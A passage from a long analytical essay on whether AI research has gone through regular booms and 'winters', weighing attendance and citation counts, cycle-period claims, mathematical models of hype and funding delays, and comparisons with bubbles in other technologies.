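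Haigh's second count comes from Google's Ngram Viewer, which plots how often a phrase appears in a large collection of books. Mentions of "artificial intelligence" rose steadily from 1970 to 1980, while mentions of the related terms "automata" and "cybernetics" fell sharply. The only pause in the rise of "artificial intelligence" came in the mid-1960s, usually remembered as a golden age. Conference figures also suggest growth, with nearly 1,000 people registering for the international AI conference of 1977.

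Neither count measures funding. Someone can stay in an interest group after losing a research grant, and a graduate student can join without ever having had one. The totals also hide differences between laboratories. SIGART's bulletin later described the American field as a few highly visible sites, many smaller ones, and some people in other subjects who thought AI might be relevant to them. Growth in the last two groups could have hidden real trouble in the first, and Haigh accepts that the leading sites may have suffered. Counts of book mentions also don't separate promotion from criticism, and several books arguing that AI is impossible appeared in these years.

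No historian or AI researcher seems to have published a direct reply to Haigh. *Broken Promises* (2018), a history of the field from 1956 to 1996, argues that a bust has followed every boom and that researchers' promises are central to the cycle, but it appeared five years before Haigh's column. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, still place the first winter in the 1970s and blame it on Minsky and Papert's book about neural networks, without citing Haigh. His argument may not have reached many readers. He made it in short opinion columns, and he calls the two counts a first step. *History of AI series in CACM*, a notice on the SIGCIS mailing list for historians of computing, mentions a version of about 50,000 words planned as a book with MIT Press, which would give critics more to answer.

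Haigh also explains how the 1970s came to be called a winter. According to TWiT's *Why "Artificial Intelligence" Is Mostly a Marketing Term*, an AI-written summary of an interview with him, insiders at MIT applied the label in the 1990s, looking back on the loss of easy government money. This would fit the figures, but a summary of an interview is weak evidence for who first used the label.

If a winter means a sharp fall in both funding and interest across the field, the 1970s were not one, because interest did not fall sharply. The evidence on funding is weaker. A yearly total of AI grants to all universities, not just the three or four that appear in every history, would settle whether funding fell sharply, but nobody seems to have compiled one.

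### The bust after 1986

The second winter is much easier to see. Mentions of "artificial intelligence" and "expert systems" in books rose sharply in the 1980s, and at its peak "expert systems" was as common as "artificial intelligence". Both then fell steeply. Haigh reports that by 2010 books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak, and that the rate was still falling.

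The fall in conference attendance from 1986 to about 1999 confirms that there was a bust, but attendance had fully recovered by the early 2010s, around when book mentions were near their lowest. Part of the reason is probably that the people at the conferences had changed. In the 1980s two general meetings dominated the field. By the early 2010s, as Haigh describes it, researchers had spread over about a dozen conferences on subjects such as robots, neural networks and computer vision, and many of them called their work machine learning. A count of conference attendance can include these researchers if the person counting decides they belong to AI, but a count of book mentions leaves most of them out.

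Teaching followed a third pattern. The ACM's first model curriculum, published in 1968, had one AI course among 22, and recommended it only for master's students and for undergraduates concentrating on theory. In 1988, just after the boom ended, an ACM task force named AI and robotics as one of nine core areas of computer science, and the detailed curriculum of 1991 included nine lecture hours on them for every student. Committees work slowly, so they may have been responding to the excitement of a few years earlier. Even so, AI became a standard part of a computer science degree while its reputation was collapsing, which would be surprising if everyone had abandoned the field.

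Attendance has since far exceeded its old peak. AI Impacts' *AI conference attendance* (2019) counted 27,396 people at six of the seven largest conferences in 2018. Attendance had grown by an average of 21 percent a year since 2011, which implies roughly 7,000 people in 2011. The AAAI meeting, one of the two that had dominated in the 1980s, drew a record 10,000 in January 2026.

Large attendance figures have also become harder to interpret. Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* (2026) notes that its totals include people who join online, which can raise participation and complicates comparison with earlier years. *Is there a future for large AI conferences?* (2026) gives a firsthand account of the record AAAI meeting, where many sessions were sparsely attended and few people looked at the posters. The 1986 peak may have been inflated in a different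 way, since meetings in those years had begun to feel like trade shows. In both booms, the totals include people who came for reasons other than research.

### Symbolic and neural-network papers

Searching for methods rather than labels can avoid the problem of labelling. Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) did this in *Neurons spike back*, using Web of Science, a database of scientific publications. They found 65,522 publications on symbolic AI by searching for terms such as "expert system", "theorem prover" and "inference engine", and 106,278 on neural networks by searching for terms such as "perceptron", "backprop" and "deep learning". A search for "artificial intelligence" found only 27,656, so most work on AI's main methods evidently does not use the term.

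The division between the two approaches is clear even among papers that do use the name. Cardon and his colleagues took the 100 authors those papers cited most and linked any two who were regularly cited together. A clustering algorithm then split the network into two camps, with McCarthy, Minsky, Simon and Newell on the symbolic side and Rumelhart, Hinton and LeCun on the other.

They counted the publications cited in each of the two larger sets for periods between 1935 and 2005, adjusted both counts for the size of the database, and took the ratio. Neural networks were ahead during the early years of cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in machines and living things, which flourished in the 1940s and 1950s. Starting in the early 1960s, symbolic work gradually took the lead. Neural networks moved clearly ahead again only in the mid-1990s.

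The ratio cannot show a winter, because it would stay the same if citations to both kinds of work fell by half. Two changes of lead, a little over thirty years apart, are also too few to establish a cycle. The first neural-network lead partly reflects whom later researchers regard as their predecessors. Hardly anyone in the 1940s wrote about "artificial neural networks", but modern papers on deep learning still cite the 1943 article by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts that first described an artificial neuron in mathematical terms.

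The choice of search terms matters especially for the winter years. Neither list includes Bayesian networks, which represent beliefs as probabilities and update them as evidence arrives, or the hidden Markov models behind IBM's speech recogniser. These statistical methods were among the most active areas of AI in the 1990s. A study that counted them as a third set of publications might show a period in which neither of the two older, competing approaches was clearly ahead.

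The study does show that the second change of lead came in the middle of the winter. Haigh describes a burst of interest in neural networks in the mid-1990s, which suggests that research on them was growing, and not merely shrinking more slowly than research on expert systems. So the second winter looks like the decline of one approach and the name attached to it, while research on another approach continued and probably expanded. This does not look like a cycle in which the whole field declines and recovers.

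### A thirty-year cycle of criticism

Chauvet (2018) makes the boldest claim about timing in *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate*, arguing that philosophical criticism of AI has come in waves that peaked around 1958, 1988 and 2018. In each wave, impressive programs lead to large claims, critics point out what the programs cannot do, progress runs into trouble, and an AI winter generally follows. He takes the pattern from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who wrote in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* of "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties".

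Chauvet chooses a few well-known critics for each wave and does not count anything, and the dates fit less well than the title suggests. Only the middle wave clearly matches its year, with major attacks by Dreyfus and his brother Stuart and by the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn all published in 1988. *Alchemy* represents the 1958 wave, but Chauvet's own reference list dates it to 1965, which makes the first gap 23 years. In the third wave, he describes the computer scientist Hector Levesque as returning to an argument "thirty years later", but the two papers appeared in 1988 and 2014. He also mentions the Lighthill report of 1973, probably the most famous criticism of AI ever written, but does not adjust the cycle to account for it, although it falls midway between two peaks.

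The last date, 2018, is also a problem because Chauvet was writing in October of that year, and nobody can tell that a year is a peak while it is still under way. The timing of the winters doesn't fit the scheme either. The first is usually dated to 1974, sixteen years after 1958, and the second to 1987, a year before the criticism that should have preceded it. No third winter has begun, as the boom is still going eight years after 2018.

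His comparison of the arguments is more useful. Critics in 1988 asked whether the inner layers of a neural network stood for anything meaningful or just reflected accidents of the training examples, and critics around 2018 asked almost the same question under the heading of interpretability. Critics also complained about the lack of common sense in 1988 and again in the third wave. This gives some support to the claim that the same sequence of hope and objection recurs, though part of the explanation is that the same people, Dreyfus and Levesque among them, kept writing. Some objections may also come back because nobody has answered them, which can happen without a thirty-year cycle.

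### Sixteen histories on one scale

Pitkäranta and Hyvönen collected sixteen published drawings of AI's ups and downs from journal articles, blogs and talks, rather than counting papers or people. They put the drawings on a common "temperature" scale by setting the highest point of each to +10 and the lowest to −10. Overlaid, the drawings show 1995 to 2010 as a winter.

The scale makes the sixteen sources seem to agree more than they do. Every drawing must run from +10 to −10, so a shallow dip ends up as deep as a collapse. The sources are not independent measurements either. People who draw such charts have usually read other histories of AI, so a mistaken date can spread from one to the next. In his lecture, which is one of the sixteen, Kautz gives only his own view of the dates. The synthesis is best read as a survey of what people believe about AI's history. It is quite informative for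 that purpose, since the years it shows as coldest do not match the usual dates for the second winter, 1987–1993.

Pitkäranta and Hyvönen use the synthesis to argue that historians have forgotten a wave, the Semantic Web. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, proposed it in 2001 with James Hendler and Ora Lassila. Web pages would carry machine-readable statements of what their contents meant, and programs called software agents would reason about these statements and carry out tasks such as arranging appointments or buying things. This was symbolic AI, though it wasn't called that, because it relied on logic and hand-built descriptions of the world. It appears in none of the sixteen drawings, and the ACM classifies it under information systems. Lassila has since suggested that researchers avoided the term "AI" because it had such a bad reputation at the time.

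The evidence that this was a large wave comes mainly from Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work. The number of results for "software agents" rose from 463 for 1990–1994 to 6,320 for 1995–1999 and 16,700 for 2005–2009, then fell to 13,700 for 2020–2024. Mentions of "Semantic Web" in books rose from the early 2000s, peaked between 2005 and 2010, then declined.

These numbers are rough, as the two researchers warn. Google Scholar indexes some subjects and languages better than others, includes duplicates, and returns papers that mention a term only in passing. Some of the totals are hard to believe. In March 2025 a search for "large language models", the technology behind chatbots, gave 6.13 million results, more than the 4.85 million for "neural networks", although the models are a recent kind of neural network. The yearly count for software agents peaked at about 413,000 without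 quotation marks around the phrase and at about 5,230 with them, so the size of the wave depends heavily on how one types the query. Its shape is more credible, because mentions in books, which come from a different source, also rise in the 2000s.

If the Semantic Web wave was real, this branch of symbolic AI was busy during the years that the sixteen drawings show as coldest. That strengthens the impression from the conference figures that the second winter was partly a matter of which work was called AI. It is weaker evidence that AI history has no booms and busts, because interest in the Semantic Web also rose, peaked and fell when its larger promises went unmet, so counting it as AI adds another cycle as well as filling in a winter.

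### Testing for a regular interval

The dates usually given for the start of the two AI winters, 1974 and 1987, are 13 years apart. This single gap cannot test whether winters recur at regular intervals, because any two dates fit some period. However, a 13-year cycle would predict further winters starting in 2000, 2013 and 2026. None began in 2000, when there was no boom left to end. By 2013 the present boom had begun, and as of October 2026 there is no agreed start to a new winter.

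Adding the collapse of machine translation in 1966 gives gaps of 8 and 13 years, which are weak evidence of a regular cycle. If 1966 and 1987 are kept fixed, and the winter between them was equally likely to begin at any moment in those 21 years, chance would produce gaps at least this even about 24 percent of the time. The gaps would be exactly equal if that winter had begun in the middle of 1976. It began in 1974, 2.5 years earlier, and dates within 2.5 years of the midpoint, on either side, cover 5 of the 21 years. The second gap is also followed by 39 years with no agreed onset, more than three and a half times the average of the first two gaps.

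It is also unclear why 1966 should count as a winter. Wikipedia's *AI winter*, in a copy archived in 2021, lists machine translation in 1966 among several "smaller episodes", along with the abandonment of neural networks in 1970. If 1966 counts as a full winter, there is little reason to leave out 1970. The table shows how much depends on such choices.

| Starting dates used | Reason for the choice | Gaps in years | Next winters if the average gap repeated |
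|---|---|---|---|
| 1974, 1987 | The usual chronology | 13 | 2000, 2013, 2026 |
| 1966, 1974, 1987 | Machine translation added | 8, 13 | 1997–98, 2008, 2018–19 |
| 1966, 1970, 1974, 1987 | Neural networks added as well | 4, 4, 13 | 1994, 2001, 2008, 2015, 2022 |
| 1967, 1987 | Kautz's date for the first winter | 20 | 2007, 2027 |
| 1966, 1987 | Machine translation in, the 1970s out | 21 | 2008, 2029 |
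| 1987 | Haigh's single winter | None | None |

Kautz's date gives a twenty-year cycle that predicts winters in 2007 and 2027. Someone who expects a crash soon can choose that date for the 2027 prediction, but no winter began in 2007. Every row with a gap has this problem, because each predicts at least one new winter between 1994 and 2008, when the histories record either a slump already under way or the start of a recovery.

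Changing the measure gives still more freedom to find a pattern. The booms in the usual chronology start in 1956, 1980 and about 2012, with gaps of 24 and 32 years. By the halfway test, these are more regular than the winters, and gaps this regular would arise by chance only about one time in seven. If the Semantic Web counts as a boom, its peak and that of the expert-systems wave are roughly twenty years apart. Chauvet prefers thirty years. Each of these is an attempt to find a pattern, and anyone who makes enough attempts on so short a history will eventually find one that looks convincing. Guarding against this means fixing the dates and the measure first, then waiting for the next event, which in AI can take decades.

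The lengths of the slumps and booms are also hard to reconcile with any fixed period. A new winter can start only after a boom has ended, so the time from the start of one winter to the start of the next is the length of one slump plus the boom that follows it. About 25 of the 39 years since 1987 came before the present boom, which has lasted 14 years so far. Each of these stretches is longer than the 13 years proposed for the whole cycle.

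## Models of how a boom turns into a winter

AI's booms and slumps have not come at regular intervals, but the same causes can still recur. Explanations of the winters mostly rely on three mechanisms. Promises may attract money before anyone can check them, a method may reach its limits, or a good idea may have to wait for computers that can run it. Writing a mechanism as equations shows what conditions it needs to produce a slump, but cannot establish that it caused a particular one.

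### Promises, money and late results

The promise loop starts with a demonstration that works, such as a program that translates a chosen set of sentences. Researchers extrapolate from it and promise more. Funders pay, and researchers use the money to hire people who produce more demonstrations and promises. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes how hype makes a venture look legitimate by playing up its benefits and playing down its limits, so a researcher who promises less than rivals may lose funding to them. The real test, such as whether a vehicle can drive itself, comes years later. Until then, funding depends on expectations, and when the results disappoint, funders have several years of excess funding to correct.

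Expectations of software agents rose and fell in about three years. In a 1996 article quoted by Pitkäranta and Hyvönen, Hyacinth Nwana warned that an information-based organisation that stayed out of agent technology might be "committing commercial hara-kiri". In 1999 Nwana and a colleague wrote that the expectations had been too high.

Researchers can overpromise in good faith. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell blames four fallacies for this. One is to assume that success at a narrow task is progress along a continuum towards general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy, and his brother Stuart compared it to claiming that a monkey climbing a tree is making progress towards reaching the moon.

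Another fallacy is to assume that whatever people find easy will be easy for machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is easier to make a computer play checkers like an adult than to make it see and move like a one-year-old. He thought this was because evolution had refined perception and movement over a billion years, and they now work so well that people do not notice how complex they are. A forecaster who makes this mistake will think that the hardest part of building an intelligent machine is done once a program beats people at chess.

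The third is the "wishful mnemonic", a term that Drew McDermott coined in 1976, eight years before he described the AI winter to the Austin panel. A programmer who names the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND may come to believe that the program understands. McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could show that it understood. Mitchell finds the same problem in the names of tests. Programs have beaten human scores on "reading comprehension" tests, sometimes by exploiting statistical shortcuts in the questions.

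The last fallacy she describes is the belief that intelligence is all in the brain and could in principle exist without a body. If intelligence depends on a body, a forecaster who considers only computation will underestimate the work that remains.

These fallacies help explain why expectations run too high, but not when funders will react. Herbert Simon said in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, yet SIGART's membership grew throughout the 1970s. Mitchell also selected predictions that failed, which would leave out any that came true or were too cautious. She expected the cycle of springs and winters to continue, and five years later the boom she was writing about has not ended.

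### Models of expectations

*Sociological cycles* (Maier, 2023) models an oversold innovation. It assumes that activity in a field, such as the number of people working in it, is proportional to its promised success, and that people respond to the gap between promised and real success added up over time, rather than to the current gap. If a is activity, E the promised success and e the real success, da/dt falls by α times the sum of E − e over time, where α measures how quickly people react. Activity therefore keeps rising for a while after the gap appears. It later falls too far, because people are still reacting to old disappointments, and the innovation ends up undervalued.

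Without this memory, people would respond only to the current gap, and activity would return smoothly to its proper level instead of swinging. In Maier's equations, the initial overselling sets the size of the swings, and the ratio of promise to reality affects their timing. Raising that ratio from two to four shortens the cycle by about 18 percent. In his basic version the swings continue forever, but he suggests that in practice people learn and the swings die down. The data he shows are for the popularity of German given names and are weak evidence about research grants, but the model does support the promise loop.

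Enthusiasm can also collapse much faster than it grew. *Opinion formation dynamics* (Hashemi, Gallay and Hongler, 2018) models a public pool of information about an innovation. Every item is enthusiastic when it enters the pool. Experts read the oldest items first and return each one to the pool as fresh enthusiasm, unless it has waited longer than a time T. By then its flaws have come to light, and the experts discard it. As the pool grows, items wait longer to be read. Eventually many items in a row have waited longer than T, and the experts discard them one after another.

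The boom's peak is T times the rate at which experts read, where T is the time it takes for flaws to emerge. If new items arrive at half that rate, the rise and fall together last 3.5 times T. Doubling T therefore doubles both the peak and the duration. This supports the idea that late results make busts worse. But the model assumes that every item eventually meets with scepticism and that no sceptic is won back, so it always produces a collapse.

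A field may lose popularity without producing disappointing results. *The Rise and Fall of Ideas' Popularity* (2024) models interest in an idea as rising and falling purely because people influence one another, regardless of the idea's quality. This is a rival explanation to the promise loop, in which late results end the boom. Counts of book mentions could not distinguish between the two.

*Modeling Hype* links expectations to media attention and to a technology's actual capability, which improves more slowly as it nears a performance limit. Preliminary simulations produced an overshoot, a slowdown after disappointment and then a recovery. The depth and timing of the slump depended strongly on how the media responded, how slowly expectations adjusted and how fast people learned. The model combines the promise loop with a method that reaches its limits, but it has not yet been calibrated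 against evidence from industry.

### A worked example of delay

A single equation is enough to show how delay produces swings. The numbers here are an illustration and not an estimate for AI. Let x be the amount by which funding exceeds what results justify, with a negative x meaning that funding is too low. Funders correct the excess at a speed k, but they act on results that are τ years old:

dx/dt = −k·x(t−τ)

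Wang (2014), in *On the Instability and Critical Damping Conditions*, derives its two thresholds with elementary mathematics. Substituting x = e^(λt), which grows or shrinks exponentially, into the equation gives λ = −k·e^(−λτ). Writing z for λτ turns this into z·e^z = −kτ. For real numbers, z·e^z is never lower than −1/e, its value at z = −1. If kτ is greater than 1/e (about 0.37), no real value of λ satisfies the equation, and funding must swing above and below the justified level.

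At the other threshold, the swings neither grow nor shrink, so λ is an imaginary number, iω. Substituting this gives cos(ωτ) = 0 and ω = k, so kτ = π/2, or about 1.57. Above this value the swings grow. Ohira and Ohira (2022) point out in *Delayed Dynamics with Transient Resonating Oscillations* that a full swing at this threshold takes exactly 4τ.

Suppose that funders act on results that are five years old. The table compares three speeds of correction.

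| Speed of correction, k (per year) | kτ | What happens to the excess | Length of a full swing | Size of each swing compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | Fades without a swing, halving about every 10 years | None | None |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | Swings that die away | About 23 years | About a fifth |
| 0.4 | 2.0 | Swings that grow | About 19 years | Nearly double |

The three rows differ only in how strongly funders react, since the technology and the delay are the same. Reacting at a speed of 0.2 instead of 0.05 does not remove the excess sooner, because the swings shrink at about the same rate as the slow correction. With a five-year delay, the excess shrinks fastest without swinging at a speed of about 0.07, where it eventually halves every three and a half years.

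Whether a field goes through cycles therefore depends on how late results arrive and how sharply funders respond to them. A funder could avoid a swing by checking results sooner or cutting funding more gently. *A Delayed Generalized Lotka–Volterra Model for Threshold Instability and Structural Recognition* (2026) derives the same upper threshold in a broader model of institutions, where a correction that would stabilise them if it were immediate causes swings if it comes too late.

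Promises can make the swings grow at a shorter delay. Suppose that any excess also attracts new money at a rate g, because well-funded laboratories make more promises. The right-hand side of the equation becomes g·x(t) − k·x(t−τ). With k at 0.2 and g at zero, the swings start to grow once the delay τ passes about 7.9 years. With k still at 0.2 and g at 0.1, they start to grow at about 6 years.

The archives suggest that delays of this order are realistic. DARPA judged its speech programme after five years, and it gave up its self-driving vehicle four years after Strategic Computing began. But nobody has measured k for any funder. The result that a full swing takes 4τ is also easy to misuse, because anyone free to choose the delay can produce any period they like. A delay of 3.25 years gives the thirteen-year gap between the winters as usually dated, and a delay of five years gives the twenty-year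 gap in Kautz's dates.

The equation also leaves out two facts about funding: it cannot fall below zero, so swings cannot grow for ever, and a funder who remembers earlier cuts might correct less the next time. Ohira and Ohira mainly study a variant in which the pull back to normal strengthens over time while the delayed reaction fades. Its swings always die out and are largest at an intermediate delay, so a longer delay does not always make a system less stable.

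### Overinvestment without disappointment

Swings can arise even when nobody reacts to old information, because investment takes time to turn into products. *Toward a new AI winter?* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) models the supply of a product, demand for it and investment in it. Investment increases supply. Supply that meets demand attracts more investment but also uses up demand, which takes time to recover.

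The outcome depends on a parameter α, which governs how quickly supply meets demand and how much investment follows. With the model's illustrative settings, the market fails to get going if α is below 0.001, settles down if α is between 0.001 and about 0.005, and swings permanently if α is higher. An extended version connects many such markets, so that growth in one technology increases the potential of related ones. If these links are strong enough, booms and busts can start even when α is 0.001.

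These booms and busts are chaotic, which means two runs that start almost identically soon diverge. The irregular gaps between AI's slumps therefore do not rule out a common mechanism, but they are not evidence for one either, since a chaotic model can fit almost any set of dates.

Roman and Bertolotti draw a parallel with the expert-systems bust, but in their model the bust comes when supply has used up the demand. No promises turn out to be false, and a technology's potential never falls. The model therefore supports the part of the promise loop in which success attracts too much money, but not the part in which results disappoint. In the chaotic regime, demand also eventually falls to zero and stays there, whereas AI recovered. They compare the model with a real boom and bust in sales of non-fungible tokens (NFTs), a kind of digital collectible, but the comparison rests on the resemblance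 between two graphs.

Their policy advice does not follow easily from the model. They recommend moderating investment and helping innovations spread between technologies, but in the full model faster spreading can cause the booms and busts. They partly resolve this conflict by favouring open standards that link many technologies, because the model is less stable when a few hubs have most of the connections.

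### When a method reaches its limits

An S-curve describes something that improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches a ceiling. The usual equation is dy/dt = r·y·(1 − y/u), where y is the level reached, u the ceiling and r the growth rate. While y is small, growth is roughly proportional to y, so it speeds up as y rises. When y is close to u, the term in brackets is close to zero and growth nearly stops.

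The combinatorial explosion that Lighthill described is one reason symbolic AI had a ceiling. If computing power doubled every two years, a program with ten choices at every step could look one step further ahead only every six or seven years. Users would see little improvement in the program even though computing power was growing exponentially.

Maintenance limited expert systems in a different way. For example, if a team can write or revise 1,000 rules a year and a fifth of the rules go out of date annually, revisions take up all of the team's time at 5,000 rules and the system stops growing. These numbers are invented, but DEC's 59 maintenance staff faced a real version of the problem. Mitchell adds that human experts rely on common sense they are not aware of using, so nobody wrote it down as rules. Adding more rules of the same kind would not have supplied this common sense.

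When one method reaches its ceiling, the field as a whole keeps improving if another method is already on the steep part of its own S-curve. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen describe the history of AI as many overlapping cycles, with each technique going through at least one and some going through several. A winter would therefore require either a gap between methods or funders who treat the failure of one method as the failure of all. The second winter looks more like the latter, since back-propagation was already well known when the expert-systems market collapsed.

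Roman and Bertolotti have a simpler model that includes this escape from a ceiling. Each of ten technologies follows an S-curve, but its ceiling rises as related technologies develop. They give the example of computer chips. Clock speeds levelled off, and chipmakers then kept transistor counts growing by putting several processors on each chip. In their simulations, technologies stagnated earlier and at a lower level if they grew fast by themselves but spread their benefits slowly. This supports the idea that fields stall until they get help from outside, but the model has plateaus and no falls, so it cannot produce a winter unless it also includes funders who react to a plateau.

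### The hype cycle

The best-known model of technology expectations is the hype cycle, which Jackie Fenn of Gartner introduced in 1995. Its five stages are a breakthrough that attracts attention, a peak of expectations, a trough of disappointment, a period of better understanding, and a plateau of productive use. The hype cycle's curve is the sum of a bell-shaped curve for expectations and an S-curve for the technology's maturity.

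Gartner's version is a drawing, but Campani and Vaglio (2014), in *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact*, supply equations. They assume that the total number of papers on a subject follows an S-curve:

C(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t−t₀)))

Here K is the final total, r the growth rate and t₀ the date of fastest growth. The number of papers published each year is the slope of this curve, which is bell-shaped:

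N(t) = K·r·e^(−r(t−t₀)) / (1 + e^(−r(t−t₀)))²

In this model, technology builds on all accumulated science, C, after a delay t*. The number of patents a year is therefore P(t) = p·C(t−t*), where p converts papers into patents, and the hype curve is H(t) = N(t) + P(t).

This sum doesn't always have a trough. Campani and Vaglio set the peak for papers at 1 and the plateau for patents at 0.5. With those heights, a trough appears only if the delay is longer than about 2.1/r, which is just over four years at a growth rate r of 0.5 a year. With a shorter delay, patents rise soon enough to make up for the fall in papers. Campani and Vaglio found lags of four to six years between the start of research and the start of technology, but no trough in their main example, organic light-emitting diodes.

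Gartner attributes the bell curve to a wave of excitement, which fits the promise loop, whereas Campani and Vaglio attribute it to a research subject that gradually runs out, which fits a method reaching its limits. Neither version includes anything that would start a second boom, so despite its name the hype cycle describes a single rise and fall. It also assumes the recovery, because an S-curve always ends in a plateau. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* notes that some scholars regard the hype cycle as a folk theory, and tests on real technologies have given it only limited support.

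### Ideas that wait for hardware

A method can also stall because computers are too weak to run it at a useful size. In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), Moravec plotted the computing power available to individual AI programs. From 1960 to 1990 it stayed at about one million instructions per second. Computers improved enormously in those years, but researchers used the gains to get cheaper machines, and more of them, rather than to give each program more power. After 1990 the power per program doubled roughly every year and reached several hundred million instructions per second by 1998.

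Moravec scaled up from the work done by the retina to estimate that matching a human brain would take about 100 trillion instructions per second. If he was even roughly right, AI programs before 1990 had about a hundred-millionth of the computing power they needed, and no clever method could have made up the difference. Chess was an exception to the thirty-year standstill because computer companies, attracted by its prestige, provided powerful machines. The standstill was therefore partly a matter of money, since a funder who cared enough could have bought a bigger computer.

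Sara Hooker makes a related argument in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). An idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Ordinary processors of the 1980s did a few operations at a time, which suited symbolic programs. Neural networks need huge numbers of simple multiplications that can run in parallel. Graphics processors, originally developed for video games, can do this. By Hooker's account, the main ideas behind deep neural networks were in place by the end of the 1980s, about two decades before suitable hardware was.

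The wait ended publicly in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network in ImageNet, a competition to recognise objects in photographs. They trained it on 1.2 million images, which took five to six days on two graphics processors. Its five best guesses missed the correct label for 15.3 percent of the test images, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up.

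Mitchell credits large datasets from the web and better training methods as well as fast parallel chips, and the 2012 result depended on all three. Hooker's argument is also hard to test, because ideas that lost the lottery leave little evidence of how well they would have done on other machines. Roman and Bertolotti's model with rising ceilings is consistent with Hooker's argument, since it allows one technology to restart another that has stalled, but they did not fit the model to AI's history.

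The timing suggests that the wait for hardware explains the length of the second winter better than its start. Moravec's figures show no change in computing power per program between the boom of the early 1980s and the bust that followed, so hardware alone cannot explain why funders and customers turned away in the late 1980s. Computing power per program then began to double every year before the winter ended, but more than two decades passed before neural networks had enough power and data to win over the rest of the field.

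## Whether other technologies go through the same booms and busts

Any new technology could suffer from overpromising, methods that reach their limits and waits for better hardware. If most do, then most should have gone through a boom and a bust, and AI's winters would need no special explanation. Testing this requires a list of technologies that includes some that never crashed. Most studies of bubbles start from the crashes, so they cannot show how the technologies that crashed differed from those that didn't.

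### Which inventions drew speculators

In *Bubbles and Crashes*, the business scholars Goldfarb and Kirsch use racehorses to illustrate the problem. Suppose that most winners of the Triple Crown ate more oats than vegetables. That would be no reason to change a horse's diet, because the horses that came last may have eaten the same. Goldfarb and Kirsch therefore used the economic literature on long waves of growth to select 58 major innovations that appeared between 1850 and 1970, whether or not anyone had speculated on them. For each one, they read newspapers and histories to find out how people at the time expected to make money from it, and they tracked share prices where they could. They counted a steep rise and fall in prices as a bubble only if a recognisable story about the technology had attracted many inexperienced investors.

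Radio and aviation had bubbles, but some other innovations did not. Goldfarb and Kirsch found no speculation at all in insulin, even though it kept diabetic children alive, and lasers and polyester had no boom and bust either.

Bubbles were more likely when nobody knew which businesses would profit from the technology, and when investors could buy shares in firms that did little else. They were also more likely when a simple story led many people to make the same bet, and when many investors were novices. Some technologies that met these conditions still had no bubble.

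The online toy shop eToys illustrates these conditions. In February 2000 its market value was $7.7 billion, 35 percent more than that of the established chain Toys "R" Us, even though Toys "R" Us sold as much in a day as eToys had in all of 1999. eToys closed in March 2001. Its investors were right that the internet would hurt toy shops, and Toys "R" Us collapsed in 2018, but much of the business went to general retailers such as Amazon and Walmart.

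Share prices can also crash while the technology does well. Goldfarb and Kirsch report that shares of RCA, the leading American radio company, rose from $43 in January 1926 to $568 in September 1929, then fell to $15 in 1932. The shares did not return to their 1929 price until the 1960s. But nearly all American shares collapsed after 1929, and more American homes had a radio at the end of the 1930s than at the beginning, so radio did not have a winter in the sense that AI did.

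The most telling comparison is between two cities that used the same invention, Charles Brush's electric arc lamps. Brush demonstrated them in Cleveland in 1879, and a few of the city's rich businessmen funded his company and its offshoots. These investors knew the people involved and could not easily resell their shares, since Cleveland had no stock exchange until 1900. About forty dubious lighting ventures tried to raise money there and seem to have got little.

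In London, companies with rights to the same system set off a bubble in the spring of 1882. The London exchange listed small companies and settled trades once a fortnight, so people could buy shares they had no money to pay for, whereas buyers in New York had to pay the next day. In mid-May the main Brush company in London lost £600,000 of its market value in three days. Goldfarb and Kirsch partly blame the bubble for the restrictive law that followed and for London's streets staying dark well into the 1890s.

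The technology and its technical uncertainties were the same in both places, so whether there was a bust seems to have depended largely on how people could buy shares. Financial History (2021) lists only financial conditions as necessary for a bubble: marketability, money, credit and speculation. It adds that a burst bubble may do little harm if investors used their own money and banks have no stake in it.

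*Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (2018), by Alina Sorescu and three colleagues, found bubbles in about 73 percent of 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000. This figure is higher than Goldfarb and Kirsch's, but the two are not directly comparable because Sorescu and her colleagues defined a bubble by the behaviour of share prices. Their result still suggests that stock-market busts are common for important inventions.

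This evidence covers only part of AI's history. Machine translation research in 1966 and ARPA's laboratories had no publicly traded shares, so no share price could collapse when officials cut their funding. The expert-system and Lisp-machine companies of the 1980s are a closer match because some of them sold shares to the public.

### How many technologies follow the hype cycle

Gartner's hype cycle describes expectations, so it can apply to research in which nobody trades shares, but it has been tested much less than its popularity suggests. In *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, Steinert and Leifer (2010) studied Gartner's energy and utilities charts from 2003 to 2009, which covered 46 technologies. For three of these (tidal power, solar panels and a cleaner way of generating electricity from coal), they compared the charts with the number of news articles and search requests.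 They strongly criticised Gartner's approach and recommended that Gartner use a mathematical model to place technologies on the curve based on measurements.

In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) searched Gartner's own databases for hype cycles and found inconsistencies in its reports. They thought the idea of hype was worth keeping, but suggested looking for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within older models of how technologies develop.

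Alkemade and Suurs analysed several thousand public statements about biofuels in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2008, and found signs of hype in all three of the fuel technologies they followed. Shi and Herniman (2023), who summarise the study in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, complain that most academic work confirms that hype exists without explaining why it rises and falls.

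They also point out that the curve's vertical axis is ambiguous, because it can stand for expectations or visibility, which can move in opposite directions. When a self-driving car kills someone, news coverage of self-driving cars increases while hopes for them fall.

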